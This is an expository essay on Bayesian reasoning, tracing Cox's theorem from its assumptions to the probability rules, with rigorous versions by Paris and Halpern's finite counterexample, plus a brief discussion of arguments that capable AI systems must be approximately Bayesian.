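# Cox's theorem, complete-class theorems and the claim that capable reasoners must be approximately Bayesian

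## The claim that a capable reasoner must be Bayesian

Bayesianism is a family of views which hold that beliefs come in degrees, that these degrees should obey the rules of probability, and that new evidence should change them in one particular way. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains the core ideas. Statisticians, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use Bayesian methods, and many would defend them simply by pointing to how well they work.

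Some defenders go further and hold that there is no real alternative to Bayesian reasoning. They point to a group of theorems, mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s, which are supposed to show that any consistent way of handling uncertainty is some form of probability theory. If that is right, a sufficiently capable reasoner, human or artificial, must be at least approximately Bayesian, regardless of how it came about or how it works internally.

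### Probability and Bayes' theorem

A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly a reasoner holds a proposition to be true. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. To state the rules for such numbers, start with a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and treat each proposition as the set of possibilities in which it holds. Writing P(A) for the probability of A, the three axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives them, are:

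1. Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
2. Normalisation: a proposition that holds in every possibility has probability 1.
3. Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other familiar rules follow from these. A and not-A exclude each other and together cover every possibility, so P(not-A) = 1 − P(A). "A and B" can never be more probable than A, because P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not-B), and the second term can't be negative.

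The conditional probability of H given E is the share of E's probability that falls inside H:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero.

The same definition with the letters exchanged gives P(H and E) = P(E|H) × P(H). Putting this into the formula above yields Bayes' theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H|E) is the posterior, its probability given the evidence.

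Suppose 1% of people have some condition. A test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive; of the other 9,900, 495 test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has the condition with probability 90/(90 + 495), or about 15%. Many people expect a much higher figure because they attend to the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is.

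Working in odds, the ratio of P(H) to P(not-H), is often quicker. A positive result is 18 times as likely with the condition as without it (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. If the two results are independent once we know whether the person has the condition, a second positive multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324:99, a probability of about 77%.

### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

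In the weakest sense of "Bayesian", a reasoner only has to be coherent, meaning that their degrees of belief at any one time obey the probability axioms. Someone who gives 0.15 to having the condition and 0.85 to not having it is coherent, and so is someone with the same test result who gives 0.9 and 0.1. Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, because coherence only concerns how beliefs fit together.

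Conditionalisation is a rule for changing beliefs. A reasoner who learns E and nothing else adopts the old P(H|E) as the new degree of belief in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as setting the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. In the example, a positive result rules out the 9,415 people who would have tested negative and leaves the proportions among the other 585 unchanged.

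Conditionalisation is a separate rule from Bayes' theorem, which only relates probabilities that a reasoner holds at a single moment. Suppose that before a test, a patient's conditional probability of having the condition given a positive result is 15%, but when the result comes back positive, the patient jumps to 60%. This breaks none of the axioms, since the patient's beliefs were coherent before the result and are coherent after it. It does break conditionalisation, which therefore needs arguments of its own.

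Finally, "Bayesian" can describe how a reasoner chooses. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good the chooser considers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over the ways the world might be, weighted by their probabilities. A Bayesian in this sense picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose treatment causes a patient 2 units of harm in any case, and the condition causes 10 units if it goes untreated. After one positive test, the expected harm from declining treatment is about 1.5 units, which is less than 2, so a patient who maximises expected utility declines. After two positives it is about 7.7, and the same patient accepts. A patient who looked only at the worst case would accept from the start, because the worst case is 2 units of harm with treatment and 10 without it. That patient might have coherent beliefs and update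 them by conditionalisation, and still not be Bayesian about choice.

### Being describable as Bayesian

Few reasoners do calculations like these, so a proof about ideal calculators would not tell us much about them. The theorems apply to ordinary reasoners because they are, in a broad sense, representation theorems. A representation theorem sets conditions on facts about a reasoner, such as which bets it accepts or which actions it prefers. If the facts meet those conditions, there exists a probability function, and in some versions also a utility function, that fits them.

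The standard example is the theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In the summary by Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, if a reasoner's choices among lotteries satisfy certain canons of rationality, then there are probabilities and utilities such that the reasoner is always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. According to Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, philosophers have given such theorems two jobs: to characterise what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the rules that beliefs should be probabilistic and choices should maximise expected utility. (Meacham and Weisberg themselves think the theorems can do neither.)

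A prior that fits someone's decisions can exist without that person using it. Imagine a clinic that tests everyone twice and treats exactly those who test positive both times. The staff follow a printed card and calculate nothing. With the error rates and costs above, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of the condition passes 20%. An expected-utility maximiser with a prior of 1% would make the same decisions, because two positives raise the probability to 77%, while one positive and one negative leave it near 2%. So would one with any other prior between about 0.08% and 11.7%. The clinic can therefore be described as Bayesian in many different ways, even though its staff use no prior.

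Davis gives a similar example about predicting job offers from a ten-question exam. Candidates need five correct answers to pass, and whether they pass predicts the hiring decision 90% of the time. Alice's program predicts an offer for anyone with five or more correct answers. Bob's program is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with tables of conditional probabilities attached. It has 1,024 numbers to estimate, which takes around a million examples. Doug restates Alice's rule as a probabilistic model by adding that it holds with probability 0.9. His model makes the same predictions as Alice's program and, in Davis's view, adds essentially nothing to it.

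Philosophers disagree about how much a representation of someone's preferences reveals about their actual beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a person could satisfy Savage's axioms and have preferences quite disconnected from their beliefs, though the best explanation of such preferences would still seem to be that the probabilities and utilities are real. Zynda (2000) is more doubtful in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, so someone who can be represented as having probabilities may not have them.

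When a theorem starts from numbers for plausibility instead of choices, "describable" has the slightly different meaning that a one-to-one change of scale that preserves order can turn the reasoner's numbers into probabilities. Mathematicians call such a system isomorphic to probability. For example, a reasoner who thinks only in odds breaks the additivity axiom. Two mutually exclusive propositions with probability 1/4 each have odds of 1/3 each, but "one or the other" has probability 1/2 and therefore odds of 1, not 2/3. However, dividing each number by one plus itself turns the odds into probabilities without changing the ranking of the propositions.

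### The argument in four steps

One more term is needed. An option is dominated if some available alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The argument then runs:

1. Any reasoner whose beliefs are consistent, or whose choices are undominated, is representable as Bayesian.
2. A sufficiently capable reasoner meets the conditions of the theorem behind step 1.
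3. So a sufficiently capable reasoner is representable as Bayesian, at least approximately.
4. So we can predict something about how such a reasoner will infer and act.

Only step 1 is mathematics, and several different theorems can fill it:

| Theorem | Starting point | Condition | What then exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox (1946) | A number for the plausibility of each proposition, given some evidence | Agreement with logic, plus requirements on how plausibilities combine | A change of scale that turns the plausibilities into probabilities |
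| De Finetti (1937) | The bets a reasoner will accept | No set of acceptable bets guarantees a loss | Coherent degrees of belief that match the bets |
| Savage (1954) | Preferences among actions | Axioms of consistent preference | A probability function and a utility function whose expected utility the reasoner maximises |
| Wald (1940s) | The expected loss of each decision rule in each possible world | No available rule dominates the chosen one | A prior for which the chosen rule has the lowest average loss (with complications when there are infinitely many worlds) |

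The choice of theorem affects steps 2 and 4 of the argument. Cox's theorem is about belief alone, and so is de Finetti's, though it reaches belief by way of betting. At step 4, these two could support predictions about inference but would need further premises to support predictions about action. Savage's and Wald's theorems are about choice, and Wald's takes the losses as given. At step 2, the reason Cox's theorem offers for expecting a capable reasoner to comply is that inconsistency is a defect in reasoning. With de Finetti's and Wald's theorems, violations also lead to lost bets or needlessly poor results, so one can argue that learning or competition would tend to remove them.

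The physicist E. T. Jaynes relied on Cox's theorem for a general account of scientific inference. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) held that once real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, only one set of rules for inference remains, and that any conflicting rules violate some "nearly inescapable" requirement of rationality or consistency. In one of Jaynes's examples, a policeman hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The man could be the owner, returning from a masquerade party, so the policeman cannot deduce that he is a thief. The conclusion is still compelling, and Jaynes wanted a theory of how compelling it is. To keep human psychology out of the theory, Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons by rules derived from a few properties we would want in a rational mind, so step 2 holds for the robot by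 design.

AI researchers used the argument to defend probability against rival schemes for uncertain reasoning, which by the mid-1980s included fuzzy logic and certainty factors. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) replied that "probability is all that is needed". The paper lists six requirements, including that a real number can represent plausibility and that equivalent problems receive the same plausibility, and cites Cox for the result that only the rules of probability satisfy them.

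Cheeseman also argued that the supposed failures of probability were mistakes in using it. In one case from the literature on medical expert systems, a specialist agreed that three laboratory findings made a streptococcus infection 0.7 probable, but did not accept that "not streptococcus" therefore had probability 0.3, because the findings were not evidence against streptococcus. Cheeseman replied that if the prior probability of streptococcus was 0.01, the findings raised it to 0.7 and cut the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3, which is the part of the earlier doubt that remained. (In odds, that is a factor of 231 in favour of streptococcus.) Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, reports that by 1988 Cheeseman was calling Cox's theorem the "strongest argument" for standard probability. Other AI researchers of the period also built on the theorem.

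Later writers turned the argument into a forecast about advanced AI, usually emphasising choice. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces this version to the AI risk writers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this argument, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to lose it something it values. Sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way, so we should expect them to behave as if they maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by asking why expected utility should be the best way to make decisions in every kind of circumstance.

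The Alignment Forum article *Optimized agent appears coherent* extends the forecast to belief. It also gives a definite reason for the "approximately" in step 3, which is that perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose an advanced system estimates the probability that a mathematical statement A is a theorem, and is later asked about "A and B", where B is a lemma that helps to prove A. Thinking about B makes A look more likely, so the system may give the conjunction a higher probability than it earlier gave A alone, without having learned anything new about the outside world. An observer comparing the two answers would see an incoherence. For step 4, the article allows for such lapses but predicts that strong optimisation will remove the violations that are harmful and easy to detect, so people today should not expect to be able to name a specific incoherence that an advanced agent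 will display.

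## Cox's theorem: how two assumptions lead to the rules of probability

On the frequency view, probabilities are facts about how often things happen. If 3% of patients have one disease, 4% have another and nobody has both, then 7% have one or the other, so the addition rule follows from counting. This does not explain why someone's confidence in a single, unrepeatable event should follow the same rule. *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (Cox, 1946) derived the rules of probability from two assumptions about plausibility, without relying on frequencies. *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961) gives a longer version.

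In *Plausible Reasoning*, the first chapter of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes restated the starting point as three requirements on a reasoning robot. First, it must represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers. Second, its plausibilities must change in the direction common sense suggests, so that evidence which makes A more plausible makes not-A less plausible. Third, it must be consistent, which for Jaynes meant that it reaches the same conclusion by every route, uses all its relevant evidence, and assigns equivalent plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge. Most of the mathematics follows from requiring every route to give the same answer.

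### The two assumptions

Write pl(A|E) for the plausibility of A given evidence E, on any scale where larger numbers mean more plausible. Cox assumed that there are two functions, S and F, which are the same for all propositions and all evidence, such that:

1. pl(not-A|E) = S(pl(A|E))
2. pl(A and B|E) = F(pl(A|E), pl(B|A and E))

In probability theory S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy, but Cox only assumed that some such functions exist.

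The assumption about negation looks harmless because A and not-A are two sides of one question. Once we have settled how plausible it is that a parcel will arrive today, there seems to be nothing left to settle about how plausible it is that it won't. (Some rival theories use separate numbers for belief and doubt, and their defenders reject the assumption for that reason.)

Cox illustrated conjunction with Sir John Maundeville, who wrote in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe this on his word, we have to think it likely that he was writing from memory and not from fancy. Given that, we have to think it likely that his memory was sound, and given both, that he or whoever told him had really seen the Ark. Cox found the same pattern in a run of luck at dice and in a long bank statement, where an error in any one addition makes the final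 balance wrong.

The second input to F is the plausibility of B given A, because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of both together. In Jaynes's example, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that they have black hair, and reasonably plausible that they have both. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but extremely implausible that both are true. Similarly, heads and tails are equally plausible on a single toss of a fair coin, so a function of the two separate plausibilities would have to give "heads and heads" the same value as "heads and tails", although the first has an even chance and the second is impossible.

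Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, checked which combinations of four plausibilities the plausibility of "A and B" could depend on: those of A, B, A given B, and B given A. All but four combinations fail in simple cases like the coin, and those four all include the pair that Cox used. Van Horn admits he has no completely compelling reason to use only that pair, but it is the simplest option and he knew of no controversy about it.

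### Why conjunction has to work like multiplication

Maundeville's story depends on three claims: he wrote from memory (A), his memory was sound (B), and someone had seen the Ark (C). Let x be the plausibility of A on the evidence, y the plausibility of B given A, and z the plausibility of C given A and B.

We can work out the plausibility of the whole story in two ways. If we join B and C first, their joint plausibility given A is F(y, z), and adding A gives F(x, F(y, z)). If we join A and B first, we get F(x, y), and adding C gives F(F(x, y), z). The story is the same either way, so

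F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and according to Jaynes it goes back to an 1826 paper by Niels Henrik Abel. It rules out many ways of combining plausibilities, including simple averaging, because the result would depend on which pair is combined first. If x, y and z are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, averaging y and z first gives 0.3, and averaging that with x gives 0.6, while starting with x and y gives 0.7 and then 0.4.

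If F is also continuous and strictly increasing in both arguments, there is a change of scale w that turns it into multiplication:

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

To see why, we can consider a chain of claims in which each has the same plausibility a, given all the earlier ones. Associativity means that a chain's plausibility depends only on its length, and that joining a chain of m links to a chain of n links gives the plausibility of m + n links. We now pick any number t between 0 and 1 and relabel the plausibility of one link as t, of two links as t², of three as t³ and so on. Joining two chains then multiplies their labels. Because F is strictly increasing, every extra link makes the chain less plausible, so the new labels are in the right order. Continuity lets us label the plausibilities in between. There must be some plausibility b for which F(b, b) = a, which we label √t, then some c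 for which F(c, c) = b, which we label the fourth root of t, and so on.

The chain also shows what goes wrong if F is not strictly increasing. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, cites an example from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, and S(x) = 1 − x. This F is continuous and associative, but it makes a chain of equally plausible links exactly as plausible as one link, whatever the chain's length. No change of scale can turn this F into multiplication, because a link's rescaled plausibility t would have to satisfy t² = t, and no number strictly between 0 and 1 does.

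Cox got to the same result by calculus. Write F₁ and F₂ for the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second arguments, and G for the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z).

If we differentiate the left side of the upper equation with respect to z, and the left side of the lower one with respect to y, we get the same expression. It must be zero, because there is no z in G(x, y). So the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not depend on y, which is possible only if G(x, y) = r × H(x)/H(y) for some constant r and some function H. Putting this back and writing v for F(y, z), we find

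dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r × dz/H(z).

Integrating and taking exponentials gives w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)^r, where w is the exponential of the integral of 1/H (w can absorb any constant factor). Substituting this into the associativity equation gives w(z) an exponent of r² on one side and r on the other, so r must be 1.

Either way, we now have the product rule:

w(A and B|E) = w(A|E) × w(B|A and E).

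Adding a certain claim to another claim doesn't change the second claim's plausibility, so certainty must have the value 1. If we choose a scale on which w increases with plausibility, a similar argument shows that impossibility has the value 0.

### Why negation has to work like subtraction from 1

Let S be the function that takes w(A|E) to w(not-A|E). Negating A twice gives A again, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions meet this condition, including S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x).

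The product rule adds a much stronger condition. Suppose rain today has value y and heavy rain has value x, and we want the value of light rain, meaning rain that is not heavy. We can start from rain. Heavy rain given rain has value x/y by the product rule, so light rain has value y × S(x/y). Or we can start from "no heavy rain", whose value is S(x). "No rain" has value S(y) and implies "no heavy rain", so its value given "no heavy rain" is S(y)/S(x). Rain given "no heavy rain" therefore has value S(S(y)/S(x)). The two routes have to agree:

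y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

With y = 0.5 and x = 0.2, the usual S(x) = 1 − x gives 0.3 by both routes. The function S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) gives about 0.214 by one route and 0.222 by the other, so it fails even though it satisfies the double-negation rule, S(S(x)) = x.

To find every solution, Cox differentiated a symmetrical version of this equation with respect to each variable and then both, and eliminated the terms that mixed the variables. This left an expression in one quantity that had to equal the same expression in another, independent quantity, so it had to be constant. Writing c for the constant, we have

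x × S″(x) × S(x) = c × [x × S′(x) − S(x)] × S′(x).

The solutions that also pass the double-negation test have the form S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m) for some positive m. In other words,

w(A|E)^m + w(not-A|E)^m = 1.

One more change of scale, p = w^m, removes the exponent. It does no harm to the product rule, which still holds if we raise every term to the same power. The result is the pair of rules that probability theory needs:

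- p(A and B|E) = p(A|E) × p(B|A and E)
- p(A|E) + p(not-A|E) = 1

Van Horn finds the exponent m by considering a proposition that is as plausible as its negation, such as a fair coin landing heads. Its plausibility on the final scale must be 1/2. If we happened to choose t = 0.9 for a fair coin when building w, then m is about 6.6, because 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about 1/2.

The additivity axiom is now a consequence. "A or B" is false only if both are false, so (leaving out E)

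p(A or B) = 1 − p(not-A) × p(not-B|not-A)
= 1 − p(not-A) × [1 − p(B|not-A)]
= p(A) + p(not-A and B)
= p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B).

If A and B exclude each other, the last term is zero. Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule in the way described earlier.

### What "isomorphic" allows

Cox compared choosing a scale for plausibility to choosing how to measure the steepness of a staircase, which we can give as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its depth.

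For the reasoner who thinks only in odds, o = p/(1 − p), we can now write down both of Cox's functions. Negation turns odds of 3 into odds of 1/3, so S(o) = 1/o. For conjunction, odds of a and b are probabilities of a/(1 + a) and b/(1 + b). If we multiply these and convert back to odds, we get

F(a, b) = ab/(1 + a + b).

If one event has even odds, and a second has even odds given the first, the odds that both happen are F(1, 1) = 1/3, which is a probability of 1/4. Adding a third and a fourth such event lowers the odds to 1/7 and then 1/15. Relabelling the sequence 1, 1/3, 1/7, 1/15 as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 turns F into multiplication, even though F does not multiply the odds themselves. The chain argument builds w in the same way.

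*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* (Podobnik and Živko, 2005) works through two other scales. If the reasoner uses a root of the probability, the product rule stays the same, but the values for A and not-A must be raised to a power before they sum to 1. If the reasoner uses the logarithm, the values in a conjunction are added instead of multiplied. An even chance is then about −0.69, and two independent even chances together are about −1.39, the logarithm of 1/4.

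Jaynes concluded that the choice of scale is a matter of how we design the robot's memory. It could store odds, logarithms or probabilities, and its observable behaviour would be the same.

### Continuity, differentiability and a rigorous version

The derivation so far has taken a few things for granted. For instance, the argument from Maundeville's three links only proves the associativity equation for values of x, y and z that some three propositions actually have. To solve it, we need it for all values. The equation for S has the same problem. Cox simply assumed that both hold everywhere, while later proofs get this from other conditions:

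| Step | Cox's assumption | What later proofs use |
|---|---|---|
| The associativity equation holds for all x, y and z | Assumed directly | F is continuous, and plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every triple of values |
| F becomes multiplication | F is twice differentiable, and implicitly strictly monotonic | F is continuous and strictly increasing |
| The equations for S hold for all x and y | Assumed directly | S is decreasing, and plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every triple of values |
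| S becomes 1 − x, after choosing the exponent | S is twice differentiable, and implicitly strictly monotonic | S is continuous and strictly decreasing |

Continuity is the weaker requirement, since every differentiable function is continuous but a continuous function can have corners. Cox needed second derivatives of F because he differentiated G, which already contains first derivatives. He also divided by F₁, which requires F₁ never to be zero. János Aczél later solved the associativity equation without derivatives, in an eleven-page proof. Van Horn does not need to assume that S is continuous. S is its own inverse, so a jump in S would leave a gap in the plausibilities, and the condition that they come arbitrarily close to every value rules out gaps.

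Jaynes thought that assuming differentiability was harmless, because a theory with non-differentiable rules would offend common sense. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, reply that neither Cox nor Jaynes justified the assumption properly. Aczél's proof reaches the same conclusion without assuming differentiability, so this objection does not matter much. But Dupré and Tipler also object to assuming continuity. They argue that propositions consist of finitely many symbols and so belong with the whole numbers rather than the continuum.

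Their own proof avoids both assumptions. It extends plausibility from propositions to unknown quantities, and requires a quantity's plausible value to rescale when we change its units. This makes F proportional to its first argument, and ordinary multiplication follows almost immediately. The odds scale fails that condition, since F(2, 1) is 1/2 but twice F(1, 1) is 2/3. Their proof therefore needs less calculus, but only because it assumes much of the scale that Cox's proof derives.

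Halpern knew of only one correct and fully rigorous proof with all its conditions clearly stated, which J. B. Paris published in 1994. It treats propositions as subsets of a set W of possibilities, and assigns a number pl(V|U) to every subset V and every non-empty subset U. In addition to the existence of S and F, it assumes:

- **Par1.** Plausibilities range from 0 to 1.
- **Par2.** For every non-empty U, pl(∅|U) = 0 and pl(U|U) = 1, where ∅ is the empty set, which stands for an impossible proposition.
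- **Par3.** S is decreasing.
- **Par4.** F is continuous, and strictly increasing in each argument as long as both are above 0.
- **Par5.** For any α, β and γ from 0 to 1 and any ε > 0, there are sets U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ U₄, with U₃ non-empty, for which pl(U₄|U₃), pl(U₃|U₂) and pl(U₂|U₁) are within ε of α, β and γ respectively.

Under these conditions pl is isomorphic to a probability measure. That is, there is a continuous one-to-one function g such that g(pl(V|W)) obeys the probability axioms, and

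g(pl(V|U)) × g(pl(U|W)) = g(pl(V and U|W)).

The endpoints needn't be 0 and 1. Any finite interval would work, and we can first convert a scale that runs to infinity, like odds, to a finite one. Halpern considers Par1 to Par4 reasonable for anyone who accepts that all plausibilities lie on a single line. Par5, the density assumption, is much more controversial because no finite set of possibilities can satisfy it. Without Par5, the theorem fails, as Halpern shows with a finite counterexample.

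### What the theorem leaves open

Apart from the values for certainty and impossibility, the rules only relate probabilities to each other and, as Podobnik and Živko point out, do not assign a number to any particular proposition. In the earlier example, a doctor who starts at 1% ends at about 15% after the positive test, while one who starts at 50% ends at about 95%, and both obey the product and sum rules.

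Jaynes derived some starting probabilities by adding the requirement that equivalent states of knowledge receive equivalent plausibilities. Suppose an urn holds ten labelled balls, three of them black, and we have no reason to expect one ball to be drawn rather than another. Swapping the labels on two balls leaves us in the same state of knowledge, so we must consider all ten equally likely to be drawn, and the probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10.

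Cox accepted this kind of reasoning for cards and dice but thought such cases were exceptional. He denied that a proposition we know nothing about should get probability 1/2. If A and B both started at 1/2, the product rule would give 1/2 × p(B|A) = 1/2 × p(A|B), so p(B|A) would equal p(A|B) for any two propositions. But a die roll of six is always even, while an even roll is a six only one time in three. Cox concluded that probabilities are undefined without evidence, and that even with evidence most are no better defined than the length of a trail of smoke.

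The theorem is only about belief, so a reasoner could also satisfy all of Paris's conditions and still choose its actions at random.

Finally, the theorem doesn't establish why a reasoner should meet its conditions. Jaynes called his requirements "desiderata" because they state desirable goals rather than facts. He granted that nobody has the authority to forbid violations, but expected that a rational person who discovered one would want to correct it. This is convincing for someone who averages plausibilities, and so gives the same story 0.6 or 0.4 depending on how they group its parts. It is less convincing for someone who takes the smaller of the two plausibilities. That rule gives the same answer for every grouping, and Dubois and Prade's example satisfies both of Cox's original assumptions. The rule violates the requirement that F be strictly increasing, but Van Horn acknowledges that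 some people do not share the intuition behind that requirement. They might hold that Maundeville's story is exactly as plausible as its least plausible part. We would need an argument other than consistency to show that they are mistaken.

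## Whether Cox's theorem holds for finite sets of propositions

Cox's proof needs the associativity equation to hold for every triple of values between 0 and 1, but consistency guarantees it only for triples that come from some chain of propositions. A finite set of propositions has only finitely many such chains. With twelve possibilities, there are about 244 million ways to choose four nested sets, each giving one instance of the equation, but these instances still miss almost every triple.

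Paris's density assumption closes this gap by requiring the triples that do occur to come arbitrarily close to all the others. But this excludes some very ordinary problems, even a pair of fair dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. The dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so every conditional probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36, and none lies strictly between 0 and 1/36. According to Halpern, Paris himself did not find the assumption very appealing.

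### A reasoner with three degrees of belief

Without the density assumption, Cox's two basic assumptions allow some strange reasoners. One such reasoner gives 0 to whatever the evidence rules out, 1 to whatever it makes certain, and 1/2 to everything else. Before a die roll, this reasoner gives 1/2 to a six, 1/2 to an even number and 1/2 to anything but a six.

Both of Cox's functions exist here. S(x) is 1 − x, and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, as in Dubois and Prade's example. "Even" and "six" given "even" both have the value 1/2, so "six" does too. But no change of scale can turn these values into probabilities. "Five", "six" and "five or six" all have the same value, so they would all need the same probability p, and additivity would require p = 2p, which makes p zero. "Not six" also has the value 1/2, so its probability would be zero too, although the probabilities of "six" and "not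 six" must add up to 1.

Several of the usual extra assumptions exclude this F. One is that F is strictly increasing. Another is Cox's requirement that F have second derivatives, which fails because F has a corner wherever x = y. Halpern explains that Aczél also assumed a function G that gives the plausibility of "A or B" from the plausibilities of A and B when the two are mutually exclusive. The three-valued reasoner has no such function, because G(1/2, 1/2) would have to be 1/2 for "five" and "six" but 1 for "six" and "not six".

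Giving the reasoner more degrees of belief would not be enough. Van Horn notes that if F only has to be non-decreasing, the rule of taking the smaller value satisfies all his other requirements, including a dense set of plausibilities.

### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Halpern's counterexample is more troubling because it grants strict increase, and smoothness too. It starts from an ordinary probability function on twelve possibilities, w1 to w12, with these weights:

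| Possibilities | Weights | Multiplied by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 | 11 |
| w4, w5, w6 | 5, 6, 8 | 10⁴ | 19 |
| w7, w8, w9 | 3, 8, 8 | 10⁸ | 19 |
| w10, w11, w12 | 3, 2, 14 | 10¹⁸ | 19 |

Dividing one weight by another gives the conditional probabilities. Halpern then changes the weights 3 and 2 in the last row to 3 − δ and 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number, but only for evidence that leaves w10, w11 and w12 all possible. The plausibility of w10 is therefore (3 − δ)/19 given the whole row, but still 3/5 given "w10 or w11".

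For any fixed evidence, these numbers satisfy all the probability axioms, because the shift does not change the total. But the product rule fails, because "w10 or w11" has plausibility 5/19 given the row, and 5/19 × 3/5 is 3/19, not (3 − δ)/19.

The odds scale also breaks the product rule, and a change of scale repairs it. To see why nothing similar works here, we can read off one value of F from each row:

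- Second row: "w4 or w5" has plausibility 11/19, and w4 given that has 5/11, so F(11/19, 5/11) = 5/19.
- First row: "w1 or w2" has plausibility 5/11, and w1 given that has 3/5, so F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11.
- Third row: "w7 or w8" has plausibility 11/19, and w7 given that has 3/11, so F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19.
- Fourth row: "w10 or w11" has plausibility 5/19, and w10 given that has 3/5, so F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19.

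We can combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. Combining 11/19 and 5/11 first gives F(5/19, 3/5), which is (3 − δ)/19. Combining 5/11 and 3/5 first gives F(11/19, 3/11), which is 3/19. The results differ, so F is not associative. Multiplication is associative, so no change of scale can turn this F into multiplication.

The reasoner never gives the same proposition two different plausibilities, because no chain of propositions in the example has the values 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in a row. The values 11/19 and 5/11 lead to w4, a single possibility that the reasoner cannot divide further.

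Requiring F to be smooth doesn't rule out the example, because the example fixes F at only finitely many points, and a smooth surface can pass through them as long as the values of F there are in the right order. Halpern chooses δ small enough that the shift never reverses the order of two plausibilities, and the large multipliers help ensure that no two parts of the example require different values of F for the same inputs. The resulting F has derivatives of every order and is strictly increasing for positive inputs. S(x) is 1 − x, and the plausibilities of exclusive propositions add.

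That last property matters for a proof by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who assumed additivity from the start. He derived F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z), which leads to multiplication if it holds for all values. But Halpern found the same gap in this proof, since a finite domain guarantees the equation for only some values. His example is also a counterexample to several later versions of Cox's theorem, including those of Heckerman and of Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, which AI researchers had used.

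With Halpern's weights, δ must be less than about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to keep the order. This is because the original probability of "w1 or w10", given that one of w1, w10, w11 and w12 is true, exceeds 3/19 by only about 10⁻¹⁹. A computer that stores numbers to 16 significant digits would record 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 as the same number.

### What it takes to close the gap

The most direct repair is to assume that F is associative and the two equations for S hold for all values. Halpern confirms that the theorem then applies to finite sets. But this assumption is hard to justify, because it is unclear why someone interested in a single finite problem should care how F behaves for plausibilities that never occur in it. Halpern finds the longer equation for S, the one from the rain example, especially hard to accept as natural. Associativity for all values is also a strong assumption because, together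 with smoothness, it already makes F a rescaled multiplication, regardless of which plausibilities anyone assigns.

Other repairs give the reasoner more propositions. Suppose Halpern's reasoner can also consider drawing a ball from a bag of three red and two white balls, and gives "red" the plausibility 3/5 whichever of the twelve possibilities is true. The proposition "w4 and red" then completes the missing chain. Grouping that chain in two ways forces F(5/19, 3/5) to equal F(11/19, 3/11), so δ must be zero.

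One way to satisfy the density assumption is to add irrelevant propositions, such as ones about the tosses of a fair coin. Savage used the same device in a different theorem. Halpern objects that we would then have to assign plausibilities to events we never wanted to consider, and that these assignments would also have to satisfy all of Paris's conditions. Alternatively, we can leave each problem finite and require the same F and S to work in all of them. The density assumption then applies to the whole family of problems, which has to be infinite, rather than to any one problem.

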